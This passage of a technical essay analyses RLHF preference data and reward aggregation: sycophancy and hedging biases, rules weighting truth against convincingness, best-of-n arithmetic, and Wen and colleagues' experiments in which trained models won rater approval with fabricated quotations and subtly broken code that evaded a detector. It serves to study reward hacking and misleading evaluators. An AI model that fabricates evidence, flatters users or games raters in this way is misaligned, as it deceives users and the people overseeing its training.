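| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The preference for agreement is small, and much of it is harmless. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less.

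Based on the 2026 study, some of the reward for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF probably came from conversations in which the user was right. The study also shows that a finding from one dataset can't be generalized to all human feedback, because results depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. For example, Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to express diverse values.

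The study doesn't rule out preference data as a cause, however. The gap of 23.4 points is large, and optimisation can magnify even a small bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could learn to agree from cases in which the user was right and then also agree when the user is wrong.

The low figure for Community Alignment has other possible explanations. A single model wrote all four answers to each prompt in that dataset, and most pairs tied on agreement. But the ties explain only part of the difference, because the preference is still weaker when they are excluded. Three of the study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent replication would be useful.

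The grader matched human labels on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99. This is good agreement, but the results for smaller categories could still be wrong. The gaps also aren't adjusted for length or other features, so if agreeable answers tend to be longer, some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for length.

### Changing one feature at a time

Matched pairs avoid that difficulty. If two versions of an answer make the same claim and only one hedges, a difference in their scores can't be due to the truth of the claim. A reward model can score thousands of these pairs automatically. The test is harder to run with people, who may guess its purpose if they see both versions, so each rater should see only one.

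Fein and colleagues used this method to find the penalty on hedged wrong answers. They put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical answers that ended with a higher confidence figure.

Reward models may have learned to penalize hedging from a real pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. A penalty for hedging therefore partly tracks truth in ordinary data, but it is a poor guide because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. In the matched pairs, reward models apply the penalty even where the hedge carries no information about which version is right.

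Length is harder to isolate. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then paired both versions with wrong answers of ordinary length. An older reward model did no better than chance with the original correct answers, but usually chose correctly with the expanded ones. It would have looked like a competent judge of mathematics on a dataset in which correct answers happened to be longer. The newer models' bias against long answers is less certain, because the expansion may also have made the reasoning harder to follow.

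A matched-pair test of a reward model also can't show where the bias came from. The raters may have disliked hedging, or they may have judged accurately while the model learned a shortcut. Having human raters judge the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations, as would training a second reward model on the same answers with gold labels instead of the raters' choices.

### Repairing what the audit finds

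Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, often choosing an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that refused it. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs that showed this most clearly. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on the safety part of a standard test, up from 8.9%, and did about as well as before on the other parts.

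This kind of repair doesn't work for persuasiveness. If the auditor in the small example reversed every choice where Team 1 picked the more polished answer, 35 wrong choices would become right and 141 right ones would become wrong. The repair has to use truth labels. Correcting Team 1's mistakes in the 50 conflict pairs alone would raise its accuracy from 78% to 95.5%, but nobody knows which pairs outside the audited sample are conflict pairs. A project could look for likely conflict pairs by running a separate fact-check and sending experts the pairs in which the less assured answer scores better.

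Other repairs change the data mixture or the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data so that rewards for agreement don't cluster in conversations where the user needs correcting. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more varied expressions of uncertainty to preference datasets. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct answers, then removed the average difference before the models produced their scores. Afterwards, the models generally scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't.

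*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias may shift optimisation pressure to another, and it cites work in which models trained to exploit only length or only sycophancy became worse on both. After any repair, the auditor should therefore repeat the count on the conflict pairs and the tests for every feature.

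## Combining the scores into one reward

Even after fixing the ratings, developers have to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines an answer's scores on several criteria into one number, because training needs a single number for each answer or a winner for each pair. The rule determines how much less truthful an answer can be than another and still score higher by being more convincing.

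As an example, three answers to the same question each have a truth rating t and a judged convincingness c between 0 and 1. A is accurate but dull (t = 0.9, c = 0.4). B is polished but mostly wrong (t = 0.4, c = 1.0). C is fairly good on both (t = 0.7, c = 0.65). These truth ratings are assumed to be right except in the last column of the table, which shows what happens if persuasive writing sways the raters and B's truth rating rises to 0.8.

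| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner | Winner if B's truth rating is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | (t + c) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 | B | B |
| 3:1 weighting for truth | 0.75t + 0.25c | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.69 | A | B |
| Product | t × c | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.455 | C | B |
| Minimum | smaller of t and c | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | C | B |
| Harmonic mean | 2tc / (t + c) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 | C | B |
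| Truth threshold | c, if t is at least 0.8 | 0.40 | out | out | A | B |
| Strict priority | t, with c to break ties | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | A | A |
| Constrained optimisation | highest average c with average t at least 0.8 | half of answers | none | half of answers | A and C | B |
| Rater's overall choice | none | – | – | – | depends on the rater | depends on the rater |

### What each rule lets an answer trade away

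A weighted sum of truth and convincingness, wt + (1 − w)c, trades one for the other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an answer that loses 0.1 in truth needs to gain 0.1 in convincingness to break even. With a 3:1 weighting in favor of truth, it needs to gain 0.3. The result can be very sensitive to the weight. B wins if truth has less than 53.8% of the weight, C wins between 53.8% and 55.6%, and A wins above 55.6%. Raising truth's weight from 50% to 60% would therefore change the winner from the least accurate answer to the most accurate one. Some compromises can't win at any weight, which would be true of C if its convincingness were 0.63 instead of 0.65.

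The product, the minimum and the harmonic mean all penalise a low score on either criterion. With the product, if an answer's truth score halves, its convincingness score must double to keep the reward the same. With the minimum, extra convincingness adds nothing when truth is the lower score. The harmonic mean, which statisticians use to combine precision and recall, lets convincingness make up for low truth less than the product does but more than the minimum does. An answer that scores 0.4 for truth and a perfect 1 for convincingness gets a reward of only 0.57.

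These three rules keep B from ranking first, but they weight truth and convincingness equally. A has the highest truth rating, yet it comes last under the product and the harmonic mean and ties with B under the minimum. Developers can give truth more weight by raising it to a power greater than one. With t³ × c, A scores 0.29, C 0.22 and B 0.06.

Multiplying the scores also requires a scale that starts at zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer with the bottom score for truth and the top score for convincingness gets 1 × 5 = 5, which beats the 2 × 2 = 4 for an answer that scores 2 on both. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same two answers get 0 and 1.

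A truth threshold formalizes the practice of checking truth first by removing answers whose truth rating is too low and ranking the rest by convincingness. Above the threshold, differences in truth don't affect the ranking. If the threshold is 0.80, an answer rated 0.80 for truth and 1.0 for convincingness beats one rated 0.99 and 0.95, while an answer rated 0.79 for truth loses to both, however convincing it is. Developers also need a fallback for questions where no answer passes, such as choosing the one with the highest truth rating.

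Strict priority ranks answers by truth and uses convincingness only to break ties. On a fine rating scale, ties are rare, so an answer rated 0.91 for truth beats one rated 0.90 even if the difference is noise and the second is much clearer. Treating small differences in truth as ties avoids this. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT did something similar, letting a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful. But treating small differences as ties can make preferences circular. Suppose three answers have truth ratings of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, each is more convincing than the one before, and differences of up to 0.1 count as ties. The second then beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third, so no single score can represent these preferences. Sorting truth ratings into fixed bands avoids the problem, but answers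 just either side of a boundary are then treated very differently.

Constrained optimisation sets a requirement for the policy as a whole. Developers maximise average convincingness while keeping average truth at or above, say, 0.8. With these three answers, the best policy gives A and C half the time each, for an average convincingness of 0.525. In practice, an algorithm can maximise c + λt and raise λ, the weight on truth, whenever average truth is too low. Here λ would settle at 1.25, where A and C score equally.

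However, an average can hide bad answers. If C weren't available, the best policy would give A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Average truth would be exactly 0.8, but one user in five would get a mostly wrong answer. Setting a minimum truth score for each answer would prevent this.

Developers can also let the rater decide how to weigh truth against other qualities. The prompt in *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) has an AI grader choose the better of two answers on each of several aspects, including honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and then make an overall decision. This means nobody sets the weight of truth in advance, but the rater can allow for exceptions that no formula anticipates. For example, a small error may not matter in a recipe but could in a drug dose.

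### Why no rule can repair swayed ratings

If B's truth rating rises to 0.8, B passes the threshold and wins easily. Combined with its perfect convincingness, that rating also gives B the best score under nearly every other rule. A still wins under strict priority or with a threshold of 0.85, but only because B's inflated rating remains below A's 0.9. If raters gave B 0.95, it would lead on both criteria and win under every formula in the table. A higher threshold also excludes more true answers, and developers can't tell from the ratings alone which ones persuasive writing has inflated.

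A short calculation shows how much a systematic bias can change the intended weights. Suppose that raters add k × c to the true value of t, so that more convincing answers get higher truth ratings. The weighted sum then becomes

w(t + kc) + (1 − w)c = wt + (1 − w + wk)c

B's rise from 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to k = 0.4. With that bias, a 3:1 weighting for truth becomes 0.75t + 0.55c, or about 1.4:1. Even if a developer gives convincingness no weight, the reward is still t + 0.4c.

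In principle, developers could cancel the bias with a negative weight on convincingness. They would have to estimate k from answers with gold labels, and k probably differs between subjects and groups of raters. If the estimate is too high, the reward will penalise good explanations, much as some newer reward models penalise length too heavily.

### The weights in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's reward models predict five scores, so Nvidia had to choose weights to combine them. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench. They used a shorter formula to train the policy.

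| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B reward model, on RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340B reward model, on RewardBench | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| 70B reward model, for training the policy | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | not used | not used |
| Standard deviation of human scores | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

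(The paper prints the 340B model's weight for helpfulness as "0, 3", evidently a misprint for 0.3.)

Correctness has the largest weight in every version, but complexity also has a positive weight, so expert-sounding language raises the RewardBench score too. For the 70B model, two extra points for complexity raise the score by 1.1, while losing one point for correctness lowers it by only 0.8. A two-point difference in complexity is unusual, at almost three standard deviations, but the formula does allow an answer to make up for an error by sounding more like a specialist. The negative weight for verbosity penalizes long-winded answers. One plausible reason is that the other scores already include some credit for length, which this term removes.

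Wang and colleagues dropped both terms from the reward used for training, so it no longer directly rewards expert-sounding language. Under the remaining formula, a polished style can rarely make up for an error that the reward model detects. Helpfulness and correctness usually fall together, and losing a point on each lowers the reward by 1.45. To recover that, an answer would have to gain more than three points for coherence, which is nearly impossible when the average is already close to the top score. Undetected errors are the greater danger because they lower neither helpfulness nor correctness.

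A score's influence on the reward also depends on how much the score varies. Coherence has 24% of the total weight in the training formula, but its scores vary so little that its share falls to about 14% when each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its score. The split between helpfulness and correctness matters even less, because the two scores are so closely correlated that moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings. This may be why the search gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65 for one model and 0.30 for the other.

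Searching for weights on a benchmark makes the choice less arbitrary, but it adopts the benchmark's preferences. RewardBench consists of chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning problems, and a medical adviser might need a much higher weight for correctness. Wang and colleagues also reported the models' accuracy on the benchmark they had used to choose the weights, so that accuracy is probably slightly too high. *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out that a reward model trained only on helpfulness needs no weighted sum and avoids conflicts between criteria. The developer does avoid those conflicts, but the raters then have to settle them when they decide how helpful an answer is.

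### UltraFeedback's two scores

UltraFeedback has two possible rewards for each answer. The first is the mean of GPT-4's four criterion scores, so an answer that loses two points for truthfulness can recover them by gaining one point each for helpfulness and instruction-following. The second is an overall score, which Cui and colleagues obtained in a separate step where GPT-4 acted as a tutor and suggested how to improve each answer.

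Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used the overall score to choose the preferred answers for its Zephyr chat model. In late 2023 the data-annotation company Argilla sorted those answers by score and found some obvious mistakes. According to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, the documentation for a model it trained afterwards, GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were highly negative, but most of the answers had the top score of 10. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. Meanwhile, it released a new version of the dataset that used the mean of the four scores instead of the overall score.

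The preferred answer changed in about half the cases. The bug can explain only a small part of that, because even if each of the 2,000 faulty examples had changed the winner for a different prompt, they would account for about 3% of the dataset's 64,000 prompts. Most of the change must have come from the switch to a different rule, including the way each rule handles ties. For comparison, two unrelated rules would choose the same one of four answers a quarter of the time.

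The new labels had surprisingly little effect on the finished model. Argilla trained its model, Notus, with the same method as Zephyr and changed only the preference data. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%. This may be because the four answers were often about equally good, so it mattered little which one came first. Notus scored about three points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but that result isn't reliable because UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA.

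Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* shows that Argilla's first version already avoided the faulty overall scores by using the mean score. The later version, with "cleaned" in its name, removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Argilla said at the time that it didn't know which rule would work better once the scores were fixed.

Researchers still use both rules. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes a version in which the answer with the highest overall score is preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, is rejected. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the mean of the four scores. Two research teams can therefore both train on UltraFeedback but treat different answers as better.

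Choosing the rejected answer at random can make a bad rule worse. In the example with A, B and C, the equal-weight mean makes B the preferred answer, and half of the resulting pairs would train the model to favour B over A, the most accurate answer. How the answers are labelled probably matters more than which models wrote them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found little difference in results between parts of UltraFeedback written by stronger and weaker models, and suggests that GPT-4's choices of preferred answers were more important.

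*Helpful or Safe?* gives some idea of what the combined labels reward. In this small study, three automatic scorers judged 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed 45.2% of the time. *Helpful or Safe?* takes this as evidence that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. The evidence is fairly weak, because 45.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and many ordinary prompts raise no safety issue. UltraFeedback also has no safety criterion. Repeating the test with a reliable truth scorer would show more directly how often a false answer wins under each rule.

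### Making a sum behave like "and"

Scores from separate reward models often have no upper or lower limit, so in a plain sum, a very high score for persuasiveness can outweigh a very low one for truth. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes transforming each score before adding them, so that the sum measures whether an answer is good on every criterion.

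The transformation replaces each reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the curve used in the Bradley-Terry model. The reference value r₀ is the score of an answer on the borderline of being good, so σ(r − r₀) acts as the probability that an answer is good on that criterion. If the criteria are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the answer is good on all of them, and adding their logarithms produces the same ranking.

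Suppose one answer is 2 points below the reference for truth and 6 above it for convincingness, while another is 1 point above the reference on both. The plain sums are 4 and 2, so the first answer wins. After the transformation, the first has a 12% chance of being good on truth and a 99.8% chance of being good on convincingness, or about 12% for both. The second has a 73% chance on each, or 53% for both, so it wins. Making the first answer even more convincing would hardly help, because its chance of being good on convincingness is already close to 100%.

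The reference values have a large effect. If a developer sets the reference for truth five points lower, the first answer has a 95% chance of counting as good on truth, and its combined chance rises to 95%. The second answer reaches only 73%, because convincingness is now its weak point. In *Reward Model Aggregation*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also stress the need for proper reference values, and report that combining rewards with logical operations worked better than traditional methods. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* tests its approach on helpfulness and harmlessness. These two goals can conflict, but a user can often see when an answer is unhelpful, whereas a false answer may look good.

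The transformed sum also shares the product's limitation of penalizing low convincingness as strictly as low truth. Treating the ratings in the first table as probabilities gives C the highest reward and A the lowest. A developer who wants A to win needs a larger weight on the truth term or a lower reference value for convincingness.

### Averaging over raters before or after combining the criteria

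When several people rate an answer, developers can average the raters' scores on each criterion and then combine the criteria, or they can combine each rater's scores first and then average the results. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference as long as everyone scores every criterion and the same weights apply to all raters. With other rules, the order can change which answer scores highest.

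Suppose two raters each score two answers for truth and convincingness, in that order. The first answer gets (0.9, 0.9) from one rater and (0.3, 0.3) from the other. The second gets (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0). Both answers average 0.6 on each criterion, so averaging across raters before multiplying gives each a reward of 0.36. Multiplying each rater's scores before averaging gives 0.45 for the first answer and 0.20 for the second. The difference comes from the covariance between the two scores, which is positive when raters who score one criterion higher also tend to score the other higher. A halo effect produces that pattern, and multiplying first would reward an answer for it, so averaging first seems safer when the reward is a product.

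Averaging raters' scores before applying a truth threshold can let a false answer pass even when one rater has caught the error. Suppose five people rate the confident Luganville answer, and the threshold is 0.8. Four don't know the facts and give it 0.95 for truth, while the fifth looks it up and gives it 0.2. The average is 0.8, so the answer passes. It would fail if every rater's score had to reach 0.8, but that rule would also reject many true answers. If each rater has an independent 10% chance of wrongly marking a true answer below 0.8, about 41% of true answers would fail. Here too, a lone low rating is better used to trigger an expert check.

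Nvidia's datasets differ in whether scores are averaged across raters before or after the criteria are combined. HelpSteer2 keeps an average for each criterion, which developers can combine later. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each rater weighs the qualities and gives one preference, and the project then averages the three preferences closest to each other.

The filters that raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference remove every pair on which those three raters disagree about the winner. Preferences run from −3 to 3 with no zero, so two on opposite sides are at least two points apart, the widest gap allowed. Mixed ratings within that limit can therefore only be −1s and 1s. Their average rounds to zero, which counts as no preference, so the pair is removed. For example, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, although two of the three raters preferred the first answer. Removing these pairs gives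 cleaner training data, but it also discards pairs on which some raters preferred an accurate answer and others a polished one, unless the dissenting ratings had already been removed. Those pairs would have been the most useful for learning how raters weigh the two qualities.

### Raters who value truth differently

Raters can agree on every score and still prefer different answers. Suppose that 60% of raters give truth and convincingness equal weight, while 40% use the 3:1 weighting. The first group ranks the answers B, C, A, and the second ranks them A, C, B. In a majority vote, B beats each of the other answers 60% to 40%. But A wins if the two groups' scores are averaged, with 0.70 against 0.68 for C and 0.64 for B.

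The results differ because a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. The equal-weight raters only slightly prefer B to A (0.70 to 0.65), whereas the raters who favour truth strongly prefer A (0.775 to 0.55). Under majority voting, A beats B only if more than half the raters favour truth. If the scores are averaged, A beats both other answers once about 22% of raters favour truth. A project that collects only votes may therefore need many more truth-minded raters to get the same result.

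*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single reward can reflect users' preferences only on average. In its alternative, each user sets a target level for each criterion. A language model scores the possible answers, and the system picks the one whose scores are closest to the user's targets.

This rule can penalize an answer for being too convincing. If a user wants truth of 1.0 and convincingness of 0.4, A is 0.10 away from the target, C is 0.39 away and B is 0.85 away. If the user instead wants convincingness of 1.0, C is closest. The rule might suit someone who wants facts without much persuasion.

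Adams and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, where each prompt has two answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a sample of 50 targets, it chose the answer that human ratings placed closer to the target 68.4% of the time. Describing the target in the prompt instead gave 57.2%, and guessing would give about 50%.

Personal targets make more sense for style than for truth. One target in the study was zero on every criterion, including correctness, which is useful for testing whether a system follows instructions but is not what most users want. *CoPL* (2025), which tries to learn individual preferences, makes a similar simplification by having each simulated user judge UltraFeedback answers on only one criterion, so users in the helpfulness group do not directly consider truthfulness. Real people who seem to care less about truth may just have missed an error, and a system that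 learned to match their choices would keep giving them convincing mistakes. A safer design would apply the same truth requirement to everyone and let users choose only how long, technical or persuasive answers should be.

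## Working out and testing what training on the combined score does

An aggregation rule only ranks the answers it is given, but training searches many possible answers for the highest-scoring ones, so even a small bias in the score can change the policy a great deal. For a weighted sum, a short calculation gives the effect on truth.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

Suppose that a policy's draft answers to a question differ in truth, t, and in persuasiveness, p. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between them. Persuasive writing sways the raters, so their truth rating is t + kp. The developer gives this rating a weight wₜ and adds a separate persuasiveness item with a weight wₚ. Raters' lapses and the reward model's errors add random noise with a variance of 1:

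score = wₜ(t + kp) + wₚp + noise = wₜt + bp + noise

Here b = wₜk + wₚ is the total weight on persuasiveness, whether the developer intended it or not.

On average, the draft that best-of-n selection keeps scores mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve: 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Multiplying mₙ by the correlation between truth and the score gives the expected truth of the winner:

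expected truth = mₙ(wₜ + br) / √(wₜ² + b² + 2wₜbr + 1)

The table uses 16 drafts, wₜ = 1 and k = 0.5. The persuasiveness item has a weight of either 0 or 1.

| Correlation r | Gain in truth without the item | Gain in truth with the item | Gain in persuasiveness with the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.88 | −0.26 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.58 |

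Half the drafts are correct if we count an answer as correct when its truth is above average. With r = 0, selection raises that share to about 92% without the item and 83% with it. With r = −0.8, selection raises the share to about 83% without the item but lowers it to about 40% with it.

The item therefore weakens selection for truth in most of these cases, but it makes answers less true than an average draft only when truth and persuasiveness are strongly negatively correlated. Truth falls when r is below −wₜ/b, which is −0.67 with the item. Without the item, r would have to be below −2, which is impossible for a correlation. If the item's weight is raised to 2, a correlation below −0.4 is enough. If raters can't check anything and their overall vote reflects only persuasiveness, any negative correlation makes truth fall.

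When r is above about 0.59, the item helps, because persuasiveness is then good evidence of truth and using it cancels some of the noise in the truth rating. With wₜ = 1, the total weight on persuasiveness that selects best for truth is r / (1 − r²). Raters who are swayed already supply 0.5, so the developer should give the item a weight of −0.5 at r = 0, which cancels the raters' bias, and about 1.7 at r = 0.8. If the ratings contained no noise, the best total weight would be zero in every case.

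A developer who watches only the truth ratings could miss a fall in truth. With the item and r = −0.8, truth drops by 0.26 and persuasiveness rises by 0.91. The raters add half of the rise in persuasiveness to their truth rating, so the average truth rating goes up by 0.19.

Selection also makes the remaining errors more persuasive, even when accuracy improves, because a false answer needs other strengths to reach a winning score. When r = 0, an answer with a typical winning score that is one standard deviation below average in truth will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in persuasiveness without the persuasiveness item and 2.1 with it. For a winner one standard deviation above average in truth, the figures are 0.7 and 1.2.

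The result depends heavily on r, and evidence from people suggests that r is often positive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback on their answers talked to an AI assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer. It persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. If true and false answers were equally common, that would correspond to an r of roughly 0.5, at which rewarding persuasiveness reduces truth very little. But arguing for a false answer is different from making ordinary mistakes, so r could be much lower among one policy's drafts.

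The correlation can also change sign from one question to the next, which an average over the whole dataset would hide. Shapira and colleagues measured something similar for agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection then made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as their theory predicted.

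### Where the calculation breaks down

In this calculation, drawing more drafts changes the size of the effect but never its direction. Going from 16 drafts to 64 increases the loss from 0.26 to 0.34. Real scores may not follow this pattern, because a score may be a poor guide to truth among the highest-scoring drafts even if it is a good guide elsewhere.

Suppose that half of a policy's drafts are correct, and every correct draft scores 1. Of the wrong drafts, nine in ten score 0, and one in ten is polished enough to score 2. Correct drafts score far higher on average than wrong ones. A single draft is wrong 50% of the time, and the highest-scoring of four is wrong only 23% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 16 is wrong 56% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 is wrong 96% of the time, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a polished error.

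Shapira and colleagues' formula covers such cases without assuming bell curves. The change in any trait under best-of-n selection equals n times the covariance between the trait and Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of drafts that score no higher than the answer. For large n, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except at the very highest scores, so the rest of the distribution hardly matters.

Experiments had already shown that true quality can start to fall while the reward keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward that equals true quality plus independent noise. If this noise were the only flaw, true quality would always rise with the reward, but more slowly. It did not always rise in the experiments, so either the noise was distributed differently or the reward had another flaw.

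*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the theory to errors that are correlated with the goal. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.) If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation. In the worked example above, the error varies more than truth even without the persuasiveness item, so that guarantee doesn't apply. The paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error (one where extreme values are fairly common), in which selecting for higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum.

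The correlation may also change during training as the policy finds new ways to score well. It would fall if the policy learned to write more believable falsehoods. It could also rise, since *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that fabrications from later in training were easier to identify.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It penalizes answers that endorse the user's false belief, just enough to hold agreement at its level before training. They did not test the correction by training a model, and using it requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the false belief.

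### The main test with human raters

The experiments by Wen and colleagues are the best-known attempt to find out how this training affects real raters. The study separates three measures that developers often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic reward used in training. The researchers trained on the automatic reward and then measured correctness and approval.

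The experiments used two existing collections of problems. QuALITY has questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. APPS has programming problems, for which the policy wrote solutions in Python. Both policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and a general one trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with human raters' verdicts at 0.59,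 nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the passage questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, did not know which model had produced the answer, and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

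| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors afterwards | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. Most raters made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain this result. The raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

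### How the trained models won approval

The raters' written reasons show how training changed the model's arguments. Both the original and the trained model made up evidence about the passages, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original model supported a wrong answer with a loose argument about publishers' costs. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including a figure for the yearly benefit to the British economy. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

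The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. The trained model's arguments were consistent and contained subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Raters also became more certain of their judgments, and more often accepted wrong answers about the passages with 100% confidence.

In programming, the trained model's faulty solutions could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, although raters' tests played no part in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's solution to the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let the rater find the mistake. The trained model divided its programs into fewer functions and used more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for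 first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

### A control and a disputed set-up

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. An answer about a passage earned a reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. The model's arguments about passages were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and raters often marked themselves unsure. For programs, raters' confidence became a better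 guide to whether the code worked.

This is strong evidence that the choice of reward caused the harm, since the training method was the same. It also shows that ignoring persuasiveness altogether has a drawback.

The first objection is that raters had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to skim. Wen and colleagues call the limits reasonable but acknowledge that they did not test raters of different abilities or more detailed forms of feedback. Much larger models could mislead people more skilfully, or could mislead them less because they have more correct answers to give.

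The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in the code are more serious. The policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. When they reran the original set-up, the policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It had stopped answering the questions and was only learning to write arguments. In the calculation, a reward model that never sees the passage puts almost no weight on truth. Accuracy should then stay flat while persuasiveness rises, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues found.

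Restoring the passages raised accuracy to 72%, but the missing passages may not have been the only problem. When Chandna and colleagues kept their newer model and removed the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the rerun of the original set-up, so the change of model, or one of the smaller repairs, must also have made a difference.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The reply is reasonable for projects whose raters never open the sources, but it fits this experiment less well because the human raters had the passage and the reward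 model did not.

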